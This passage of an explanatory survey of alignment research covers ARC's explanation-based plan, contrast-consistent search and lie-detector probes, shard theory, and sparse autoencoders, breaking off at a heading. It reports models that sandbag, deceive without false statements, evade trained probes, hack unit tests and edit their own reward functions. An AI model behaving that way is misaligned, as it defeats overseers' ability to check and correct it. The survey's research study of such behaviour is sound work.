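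Matolcsi's biggest worry was what ARC calls empirical regularities. GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the training text does, and nothing inside the network explains the fact any further, so an explanation has to take such facts as given. But if it can take anything as given, it could assume that "the model behaves well when asked to", and would then be useless for detecting a model that behaves well only during testing. Matolcsi didn't see how ARC could decide which facts an explanation may take as given.

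A second worry was capacity allocation, or how to divide limited compute among all the things one could explain. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects the two. A search for good explanations would be rewarded for discovering gravity, so it could use up its compute on physics the model doesn't know and never get to the part of the network that matters for safety. Models also use the internet and other outside tools, and Matolcsi never understood how an explanation drawn from a model's weights could account for how those tools work.

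One ARC researcher at first replied that a theory of explanation would be valuable even if it couldn't handle empirical regularities. He later conceded that any realistic use in alignment would have to handle them, because the models that matter learn from real data.

Christiano answered in 2026 that ARC had changed its position. In 2025 it was willing to accept some logical facts, such as the value of a queen in chess, as regularities without further explanation. It now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational setting. For example, ARC should be able to calculate how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning more accurately than by playing out games. Only facts about outside data may go unexplained, and ARC would prefer the simplest set of facts that fits. "Obama follows Barack" is very simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as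 complicated as the model, so a search for simple facts would not select it.

He also thought that ARC no longer needed capacity allocation to explain a network. ARC would look for a single explanation of the whole network, about as large as the network itself, instead of choosing what to explain. An estimator would use this explanation with whatever computing time it had, and unimportant details would only add to the time. He acknowledged that the allocation question returns when ARC has to decide which facts about the outside world to include.

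These replies make the plan much easier to test. If ARC can't explain a chess program, it can no longer say that the unexplained part was a brute fact. But the replies answer Matolcsi by assuming a more powerful estimator, which nobody has built for a trained network. Christiano said that the changes make the agenda look a lot more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond.

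### The plan in 2026

In Winer's account, ARC would watch a network's training and detect structure as it forms. It would turn this structure into advice for an estimator, use the estimator to calculate the chance of a catastrophe, and train the network to reduce that chance. ARC wants to watch the training because most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no efficient method could learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. A finished network's workings might be scrambled in this way, but an observer who saw them form could have recorded them.

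Winer says ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem about how to describe structure and use it in an estimator. He thinks good toy examples would be a huge win and continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag". Mechanistic anomaly detection is now an optional part of the plan, and ARC has mostly set it aside. Nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and Winer could not say how it would work. ARC has also spent very little time lately on which behaviour it should train a model towards, which Winer considers the most neglected part of the agenda.

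In August 2026 Christiano returned to ARC as executive director and explained why in *Returning to ARC*. He sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and considers ARC's approach the most promising backup. The approach depends on two assumptions. The first, which he thinks very likely, is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation of a behaviour is not much harder than finding the behaviour. Mathematicians have explained most of the surprising patterns they found by hand. Training now finds far more complicated patterns automatically, and Christiano hopes that a similar automatic search can find the explanations.

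He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. These goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically, including models trained on real-world data, and to use those explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will cut the total risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He also thinks there is a significant probability that, if the plan is going to fail, ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027.

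The forecast gives both odds and a date, which few agendas do, but it would be more useful if Christiano had said exactly which result would count as failure. His answers to commenters give some indication. He said that ARC would give up on any method that scales worse than training, and that explaining the networks in AlgZoo would be a huge milestone. AlgZoo is ARC's collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. One that handles ten numbers has only 432 parameters, but ARC cannot yet explain it to its own standard. A commenter claimed to have explained it, but the work is in a private repository and an AI system wrote the summary, so outsiders can't easily check the claim. As of autumn 2026, ARC's blog had no research newer than Winer's account.

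### What has happened to the diamond

The explanations ARC now wants would not contain statements like "the model is not trying to win". A commenter asked Christiano how such an explanation could expose a chess program that sometimes plays badly on purpose. He replied that the explanation would capture whatever makes the program lose, so the estimated chance of winning would fall in those games. To detect an attempted takeover, one could estimate how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong.

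The same approach would work for some versions of the vault problem. One could estimate the chance that someone who opened the vault would find it empty, instead of asking a reporter whether the diamond is there. A photograph placed in front of the camera would not change that estimate. If ARC gets the approach to work on trained networks, it could solve the cases where some check would reveal the truth but is too slow or expensive to carry out every time.

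The 2021 report also covered tampering that no check would reveal. Estimating what investigators would find does not help in that case, because they would find nothing wrong. Christiano suggested asking what they would find if they first shut down all AI systems, and thought that reliable answers to such questions would provide most of what he wants. He acknowledged that this is far from foolproof, and that ARC will eventually need a way to refer to the causes of what people observe, not just the observations. Mechanistic anomaly detection was ARC's attempt at this. Postponing this work is reasonable while nobody can explain a trained network, but until it is done, even complete success at estimating what random networks do would not solve the problem of choosing between the two reporters.

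## Contrast-consistent search

ARC rejected methods for reading a model's knowledge as soon as it could describe a way for them to fail. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) instead studied the problem through experiments on existing models. They hoped to train a probe, without labels, to identify from a model's activations which statements the model takes to be true. Avoiding labels was meant to keep the probe from learning labellers' mistakes, and the method might work even on questions nobody can answer. In a companion essay, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns hoped such methods could recover the beliefs of systems that know more than people do.

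Burns and colleagues started from a logical property of truth, which is that if "yes" is the right answer to a question, "no" is wrong. They expected few other features of a model's activations to fit this pattern, so searching for one that does should find the feature that represents truth.

### The method and its first results

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) has four steps:

1. Turn each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
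2. Run the model on both texts and record the activations at the end of each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activations from every "No" text. Otherwise the most obvious difference within each pair would be its last word.
4. Train a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".

Training minimises the average of this loss over all the pairs:

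(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second pushes the smaller probability towards zero, because a probe that always answered 0.5 would be perfectly consistent but useless. For p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is

(0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05

Always answering 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25.

The probe sorts answers into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate on the test data, so their evaluation used a little information from the labels. They suggested avoiding this with conjunctions. "A and B" is false whenever either part is false, and this rule wouldn't hold if the true and false groups were swapped. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang later used this idea in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised.

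The 2022 experiments covered six language models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and questions about short passages. The main baseline was the model's choice of answer, adjusted so that it chose each option half the time. The averages exclude one model that had trained on most of the test datasets. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the baseline and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Well over half of the average gain over the baseline came from one model, T5, and CCS did slightly worse than the baseline on another.

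Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, to see whether CCS would still work when the model's answers got worse. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. It was the closest they came to separating a model's knowledge from its output. But the misleading examples hardly affected most of the models, and correctly answered examples had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have caused UnifiedQA's drop. The team did not test models that were actively lying.

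### What the probes had found

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, reran the experiments and added a baseline missing from the original paper, untrained probes with random weights. On some easy datasets, these probes averaged 75% accuracy. They can beat 50% because the evaluation allows swapping "true" and "false". One of the CCS researchers replied that going from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors, and that the success of random probes suggests truth is prominent in the activations.

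Roger then trained CCS repeatedly, forcing each new probe to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds, so he concluded that there are many truth-like directions and that identifying the model's beliefs might be hard. The CCS researcher suspected that the 20 probes all classified statements in much the same way. This is possible even for probes at right angles. If every true statement had activations (1, 1, 1) and every false one (−1, −1, −1), each of the three numbers would make a perfect probe, and all three probes would agree. The important question is whether the probes disagree on questions that people can't answer, and the experiment did not test this.

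A more damaging result was that the probes' loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.2, which is the loss from answering 0.4 every time. The probes were often inconsistent but still accurate, so consistency could not fully explain their accuracy.

Burns and colleagues had already tried a simpler method, principal component analysis (PCA). It takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. PCA reached 70.1%, almost as good as CCS. Scott Emmons argued in 2023 that the contrast pairs therefore do most of the work and the new loss adds little. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, largely agreed after finding that CCS and PCA make similar predictions. The two methods are less different than they look, though. If x and y are the scores of the two texts in a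 pair, both averaging zero after normalisation, the variance of their difference is

E[x²] + E[y²] − 2E[xy]

This is large when the scores are far from zero and have opposite signs, so PCA also favours confident and consistent answers.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested CCS on plain sentences and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On Meta's LLaMA 30b, the probes achieved very low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. One probe had learned to detect the word "not", giving an average probability of 0.99 to sentences without a negation and 0.01 to those with one. The failure is partly one of normalisation, because these probes were small neural networks, and a linear probe could hardly have separated the two groups so cleanly after each group's average had been subtracted.

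Labels did not solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann also trained probes on labelled statements about several topics and tested them on scientific facts. One probe was right about 83% of the facts but only 41% of their negations, which is worse than guessing. Later researchers improved how probes handle negation by adding negated statements to the training data, but this only helps with differences between training and test data that someone has thought of.

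### Why consistency does not identify knowledge

Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proved that the problem comes from the loss itself, because a probe can minimize it by tracking any property that divides the questions into two groups. The probe sets p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question in one group and does the reverse for the other. Its two answers always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero.

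For example, suppose the task is to say whether film reviews are positive, and each prompt ends with a random word, "Banana" or "Shed". Each cell below gives the probabilities for "positive" and "negative":

| Review | Random word | Probe that tracks the review | Probe that tracks the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | Shed | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Praise | Banana | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Complaint | Shed | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
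| Complaint | Banana | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both probes have zero loss, though the second is right only half the time. The loss requires opposite answers within each pair but doesn't depend on which answer gets the 1, so with 1,000 questions, all 2^1000 ways to assign the answers have zero loss. Requiring more logical consistency would not be enough to fix this. Levinstein and Herrmann pointed out that the probabilities of "true and commonly believed" also add up correctly, because a statement either is both of those things or it isn't.

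The proof doesn't show that CCS will learn an arbitrary property. A linear probe can't represent most of the 2^1000 assignments. Which of the others it learns depends on what is prominent in the activations, so CCS can find truth only if truth is prominent there.

The experiments showed that these methods can detect features other than the intended one. Farquhar and colleagues added the random words to film reviews and ran Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%. PCA mostly sorted the prompts by the random word instead, and so did many CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic version, the researchers added the opinion of a character called Alice to each prompt, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third test, they described Alice in the prompt as always giving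 wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then reproduced her wrong answers about companies but remained accurate on other topics. PCA remained accurate on companies too.

Burns had expected a model to represent only a few truth-like features, so that researchers could list them and pick out the model's own beliefs with a little extra information. Farquhar and colleagues doubted this because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each such set of beliefs is roughly consistent. This seems right, and it is the human simulator problem with many possible humans. But the experiments are weaker evidence for it than they appear because, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged, a probe could predict Alice's stated opinion just by checking whether the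 word "positive" or "negative" appears twice.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to remove such distractions by grouping similar prompts and normalising each group separately. In the example above, this means subtracting separate averages for "Banana" and "Shed" prompts. The method can help with distractions that divide the prompts into clear groups, but it cannot distinguish a model's own beliefs from those of a character the model is simulating.

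### Models with a known lie

Researchers needed models whose knowledge and answers differ in a known way. EleutherAI finetuned models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested probes on these models across 12 datasets. Simple probes could often recover the correct answer when the model gave a wrong one, even on harder questions than those used to train the probes. EleutherAI also used the models to test anomaly detection.

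This supports an important part of the original hope, that correct information can be read from the activations even when the output is wrong. But the most useful probes were trained with labels for the easier questions. The errors were also artificially added to a model that could already answer correctly, and a model that developed deception on its own might store the correct information differently.

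### Labels that predict each other

Burns and Roger were both among the authors of a later attempt to do without labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looked for labels that a pretrained model finds mutually predictable. Let yᵢ be the label of example xᵢ. The main part of the score is

Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

Suppose the two claims to label are "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests". If the first is labelled "true", the model gives "true" a high probability for the second, so labelling both "true" scores well. Labelling both "false" scores lower, because the model already associates "harmless" with honesty. The score therefore shows which group of claims is the true one, which CCS could not determine. A separate penalty rules out contradictions,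 such as labelling two different answers to the same sum as correct. The algorithm starts with a few random labels, then adds and revises labels to raise the score. Finally, the researchers train the model on the resulting labels.

| Task | CCS | Mutual predictability | Training on existing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
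| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The labels in the last column are correct answers for the first two tasks and ordinary human ratings for the third. The comparison with CCS is not entirely fair, because the new method retrains the model and CCS fits only a small probe. Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model that needed no human labels. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

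The test most relevant to latent knowledge was guessing whether a man or a woman had written a blog post. People were right about 60% of the time. The unsupervised method reached about 80%, the same as training on correct labels. A method that only reproduced human judgements would presumably have done worse.

Mutual predictability works only for concepts already prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, the method did no better than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. It treats the pretrained model as a set of prior expectations, and the most coherent set of answers as the one that takes the least information to describe given those expectations. A method that seeks coherence should therefore succeed when pretraining already favours the right answers, but it is hard to check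 whether pretraining does so on questions people can't answer.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, again including Roger, argued in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) that the usual datasets make these methods look too good. They built datasets in which something other than truth was more prominent, true and false answers were unequal in number, or the model could not answer some questions definitively. Neither the unsupervised methods nor methods trained on easy labelled questions to generalise to hard ones did reliably well on any of these challenges. Combining approaches helped only partly. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* had already reported the problem with unequal numbers for CCS in 2023.

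### Lie detectors in 2026

Much of the recent work uses labelled examples to build lie detectors, a more modest aim than discovering beliefs without labels. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested two activation probes, a classifier based on the model's output probabilities, and a judge that read the model's written reasoning. In tests on 31 models with up to a trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on more capable models when prompts told the models to lie. Cooney then trained 13 models to lie and used their written reasoning to check that they believed something else. Both activation probes and the output classifier did much worse on these models. The judge still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, but partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs showed up in their reasoning.

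Later evidence also supports the worry about simulated characters. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, especially when comparing right and wrong answers from the same character. These probes were trained on labels, so supervised methods have this difficulty too.

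Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models can reliably mislead without stating anything false. Developers can also train a model to evade a probe, as *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) demonstrated against its own method. The paper recommends using probes alongside other checks in an audit. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog similarly argues that lie detectors would make it harder for a model to hide things, though they would not make it aligned.

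The best-supported part of the 2022 hope is that models contain usable information about truth beyond what they output, and that people can sometimes extract it without labels. The stronger hope was for a method that people could trust on questions they can't check, even when the model might be misleading them. Nobody has demonstrated such a method, and the 2026 results make one look further away than the original accuracy figures suggested.

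## Shard theory

Shard theory is about what a trained agent comes to want. Alex Turner had spent years on impact measures and on theorems about ideal reward maximisers. In early 2022, he and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, noticed "glaring problems" in the classical arguments about AI risk and worked out shard theory in response, according to Turner's website, TurnTrout.

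### Many drives instead of one goal

A shard is a part of an agent's decision-making that past rewards have built up and that becomes active only in certain situations. In Turner and Pope's example, a baby tastes juice, and the sugar triggers a reward in the brain that strengthens whatever led to the drink. Later, the baby reaches for a juice pouch when it sees one. The baby may also acquire shards for toys and adult company, and switch between them in a way that looks irrational for an agent with one fixed goal.

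Turner and Pope expected most shards to be about things in the agent's picture of the world, such as juice, rather than the reward itself. Some shards are little more than reflexes, while others pursue a goal across many situations. Someone who wants to stay healthy might avoid walking past the sweet shop, so the desire for sweets is rarely triggered or rewarded. Turner and Pope thought the more strategic shards would gradually gain control this way.

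If researchers understood how a schedule of rewards produces values, they could design one that produces good values, without having to write a reward function that is safe to maximise. Turner sketched such a training plan for an AI that would value diamonds. The evidence for shard theory came mainly from people. In a 2023 interview with Pope, AXRP described the theory as focusing on similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime.

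### Why an agent might not want its reward

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is the theory's best-known essay. It concerns policy-gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes PPO. In the simplest version, the agent tries an action a in a situation s, and the algorithm then changes the network's weights θ by

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability the agent gave to the action it took, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of change in the weights that raises that probability fastest. R is the reward that followed, and α sets the size of the step. Suppose a robot uses a score for each action to choose between putting rubbish in the bin and walking past it, and starts out equally likely to do either. If it bins the rubbish and R is 1, then with α set to 0.4 the score for binning rises by 0.2 and the score for walking past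 falls by 0.2. The probability of binning rubbish goes from 50% to about 60%.

Nothing in this calculation makes the robot want reward. If it acted because it recognised rubbish, the update will tend to strengthen that connection. Turner thought the most direct way for an agent to become devoted to reward was to be thinking about reward already when it acted. (He originally wrote that these methods always strengthen the computations behind a rewarded action, but corrected this in November 2022, since it is not true in general.)

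In the essay, Turner argued that reward is not by definition an agent's goal, because the role of reward is to shape the agent. He also predicted that deep reinforcement learning would not produce agents that mainly value reward for its own sake. He called an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He allowed that agents might have a weaker interest in reward, as many people do.

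To the obvious objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, Turner answered that evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who care about other things. If the goal in training is always the only red object in sight, training selects just as strongly for agents that seek red objects. An agent that cares about tidying also has a reason not to take over its reward button, because doing so might stop it caring about tidying. Some algorithms are proven to end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but the proofs assume that the agent keeps trying everything. Turner wrote that the same logic would imply that a person is bound to cross the world for cocaine.

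### Which claims can be tested

Several of the theory's claims lead to predictions that experiments can check:

- A trained agent has several goals, and features of its situation predict which one it will pursue.
- Researchers can find these goals inside the network and change one without changing the others.
- The record of past rewards predicts which goals an agent will form.
- Networks with different designs acquire similar values from the same training.
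- Ordinary reinforcement learning does not turn a system into a reward optimiser.

Other claims are too loose to test. Turner and Pope gave no procedure for finding a shard in a network, so nobody can count an agent's shards. They also did not specify how shards influence the agent's plans, how much weight each one has, or how quickly the strategic ones take over. Defenders answer that the theory cannot explain just any behaviour, because a shard has to come from earlier rewards. This is a constraint for a small agent whose whole training history is on record, but a much weaker one for people.

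### The cheese in the maze

The most direct test used a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner. Turner's team recorded their individual predictions during the project to guard against hindsight, as he explained in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023).

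In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Using three distances, they predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps, so a simple preference for quick rewards does not explain the network's choices.

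Halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of activations) seemed to track the cheese. The team replaced their activations with values from other mazes, much as in causal scrubbing. This changed the network's most likely move at the split in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations at that layer to a high value often sent the network towards the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so there were probably other cheese-seeking circuits that the team had not found.

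They also subtracted the network's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this "cheese vector" from the network's activations made it much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top-right corner had an effect only when added.

These results support the prediction that agents learn several goals that depend on context. They are weaker evidence that researchers can edit an agent's desires, since removing the cheese vector often had the same effect as preventing the network from seeing the cheese. They provide very little evidence about whether agents seek reward, because the network saw only pictures of mazes and had no obvious way to form a concept of reward or to interfere with it.

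### Steering and routing

The same trick works on language models. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They then added the difference between the activations while the model was writing:

h′ = h + c · (h₊ − h₋)

Here h is the model's normal activations at one layer, h₊ and h₋ are those for the two prompts, and c sets the strength. With a vector for weddings, over 90% of continuations by GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it. Another vector reduced the average toxicity score of Meta's OPT model from 0.134 to 0.112, but also made the text less fluent. The method needs only one pair of prompts and no training.

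Later versions averaged the difference over many pairs of examples, making the vector less dependent on the wording of one prompt. Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tried trained steering vectors on Gemini models. The vectors improved scores on a test of truthfulness, but the team ended the project after a newer version of Gemini responded better to prompting and the vectors no longer beat a good prompt. Activation steering is a by-product of shard theory. The maze work helped inspire it, but the method only requires that adding a vector changes what a model writes about, whether or not the model has shards.

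Gradient routing controls where in a network learning takes place. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues let the whole network process each example but allowed only a chosen part to learn from it. In one experiment, they trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers, routing what it learned about the digits 0–4 to one half of those numbers and what it learned about 5–9 to the other half. A second network that saw only the half for 5–9 could reconstruct those digits but produced nearly the same image for all digits from 0–4.

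Cloud and colleagues routed a language model's learning about the word "California" to a single activation at each of several layers. Related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" ended up there too, although nobody had routed them. This spillover helps when developers want to remove a dangerous ability but can label only some of the relevant data. In another experiment, they trained small models on children's stories, routed what the models learned about forests into extra units, and then deleted those units. When only some of the forest stories had labels, this worked better than leaving the labelled stories out of training.

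The last gradient routing experiment came closest to shard theory. An agent in a simple grid learned to go to diamonds and to ghosts, with a separate module for each. Deleting the ghost module steered the agent towards diamonds, even when only 1% of the training data had labels. But the researchers had built this separation in, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces separate drives. Gradient routing is best seen as a by-product of shard theory. It follows the theory's practical advice to shape what happens inside an agent instead of looking for a perfect reward.

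Turner's more recent work on reward hacking is a better test. In August 2025 he, Ariana Azarbal and Victor Gillioz prompted a language model to exploit the tests on its tasks, discarded every answer that did so, and trained the model on the rest without that prompt. The model nonetheless exploited tests more often afterwards. The reasoning in the answers they kept still dwelt on exploiting the tests, and training had apparently strengthened that habit. This supports the idea that training can reinforce the thoughts behind an action as well as the action, though the team trained the model to imitate written answers and didn't use reinforcement learning. They later reversed the method by generating answers with a prompt that discouraged cheating, then training the model as if the prompt had permitted it. This reduced several kinds of cheating without any improvement to the reward.

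### Criticism of the theory

Some critics said that shard theory only restated what machine-learning researchers already assumed, that networks are bundles of heuristics. Turner replied that he was more interested in how simple heuristics interlock and build up to intelligence, but he never published a formal account of how they do. He later said that he had burned out before getting past the introductory material, partly because people told him that everyone already knew it. He also said that he had decided to get results from experiments.

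Others thought the theory neglected its most important question, how a bundle of drives becomes a rational agent. Turner pointed to his diamond plan, which discusses how an agent's drives might settle into a more consistent set of goals. The theory itself predicts that strategic shards will take over, so a very capable agent could end up much like the single-minded maximiser that shard theory was meant to replace. Its goal would come from past training and might not be reward, but the agent could still be dangerous if that goal were wrong.

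The claim that designers could reliably shape an agent's values also looks doubtful. Even the small, similarly trained networks in the debate over natural abstractions learned different representations of the same task, and networks with different designs can diverge more. If values depend on chance as much as these representations do, a carefully planned series of rewards might not produce the intended values. Another objection to Turner's diamond plan was that training a robot on little besides diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds, not a general intelligence that values them.

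Shard theory's account of human values is also open to question. It assumes that most of the cortex starts out blank and learns by prediction and reinforcement. One critic objected that many human values are strongly heritable. This objection isn't decisive, because genes could affect which experiences the brain rewards, but it makes upbringing a less reliable guide to people's values. In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) found that the theory's emphasis on context fits psychological research on conditioning, but that the theory ignores top-down influences in the brain, which may make value learning less local. Shard theory could still be right about AI if it is wrong about people, but it would lose most of the evidence that inspired it.

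### Do trained models seek reward?

Turner limited his essay to policy-gradient algorithms without a built-in model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) notes that the pseudonymous writer gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The restriction may not protect Turner's claim much, because a simple algorithm can produce a network that itself learns and plans to get reward. Another critic offered to bet that DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its world, would usually find the cheese after the same maze training. As tasks become more varied, fewer stand-ins for reward fit all of them, so training increasingly favours agents that pursue reward directly.

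Recent models reason about how their work will be scored, as METR found in the Hugging Face attack, and some cheat when they can. Christiano thinks this evidence makes reward-seeking look more likely, though he says it is unclear whether more of the current kind of training would make reward-seeking robust.

Turner replied on TurnTrout in December 2025 that "reward hacking" covers two different things. One is finding an unintended way to do well, such as hard-coding the answers to a test. The other is reward optimisation, in which a model wants the score itself and would, for example, overwrite the code that calculates it. Turner argued that almost all known cases are of the first kind. A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it is optimising for reward, because a model that writes "to get higher reward" may just mean doing well, may be copying how people describe AI, or may want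 reward as a means to something else.

Turner's best evidence was a 2024 Anthropic study that trained a model on increasingly serious kinds of cheating, then gave it the chance to edit its own reward function. Turner reported that it did so 8 times in 33,000 trials. Anthropic's announcement gave 45 in 32,768, still only 0.14%. But a model without the earlier training in cheating never did it in 100,000 trials, so the cheating had generalized to some extent.

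Turner retracted one argument he made in 2022, that an agent would acquire other goals before it learned what reward was. Language models learn about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, from their training text before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did, but still predicts that standard training will not produce one spontaneously. He would concede if a published result showed a system that chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings and tried to influence the reward signal itself.

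That last condition is stricter than his 2022 definition, which required only that an agent reliably prefer reward to completing the task. In 2025 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues came close to testing the original version. They gave coding models tests that contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by disobeying the instructions. In one set of tasks, GPT-5 passed this way about three quarters of the time. The rate depended heavily on the prompt's wording, which fits a context-dependent drive better than a fixed desire for reward. But such a model would not count against Turner's prediction unless it also tampered with the scoring, even though its users would get code that passes the tests and does the wrong thing.

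## Sparse autoencoders

Turner's team had to search a small maze-solving network by hand to find the channels that tracked cheese. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) automate this kind of search. An SAE breaks a network's activations into thousands or millions of simpler parts, called features, without anyone specifying beforehand what to look for. Researchers hoped these features would be the concepts the network uses in its computations. Few other alignment agendas have been compared as thoroughly with simpler baselines.

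### Why single neurons are hard to read

Most neurons, the units of a neural network, respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to find concepts by looking at single neurons. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In one small language model, Anthropic found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, under which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B, for example, has 2,304 activations at each layer's output, so that space has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, where 0 means a right angle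 and 1 means the same direction. Features therefore barely interfere with each other as long as only a few are active at once.

An SAE tries to recover these directions. It approximates an activation vector h by adding up directions d₁ to d_m from a learned dictionary:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Here b is a constant vector. An encoder network computes the coefficients z from h, and most of them are zero. For Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary might hold 73,728 directions, with about 160 in use for any one word. Training minimises the average of

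‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises active features. Every direction has length one, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions to match.

To see the trade-off, suppose that h has a component of size a along one direction, and that no other feature overlaps with it. The SAE then has to minimise (a − z)² + λz, and the best choice is z = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ at 0.4, a component of 0.1 is too small to activate the feature. A component of 1 activates it at 0.8, for a loss of

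0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.36

The L1 penalty in early sparse autoencoders (SAEs) removes weak features but also makes every strong one look weaker than it is. Later designs avoid this bias. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest coefficients, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature.

A sparse autoencoder produces a list of numbered directions, called features, and researchers still have to work out what each one means. They usually show a language model the texts that activate a feature most strongly and ask it for a description. They then test whether the description predicts which other texts activate the feature.

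### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

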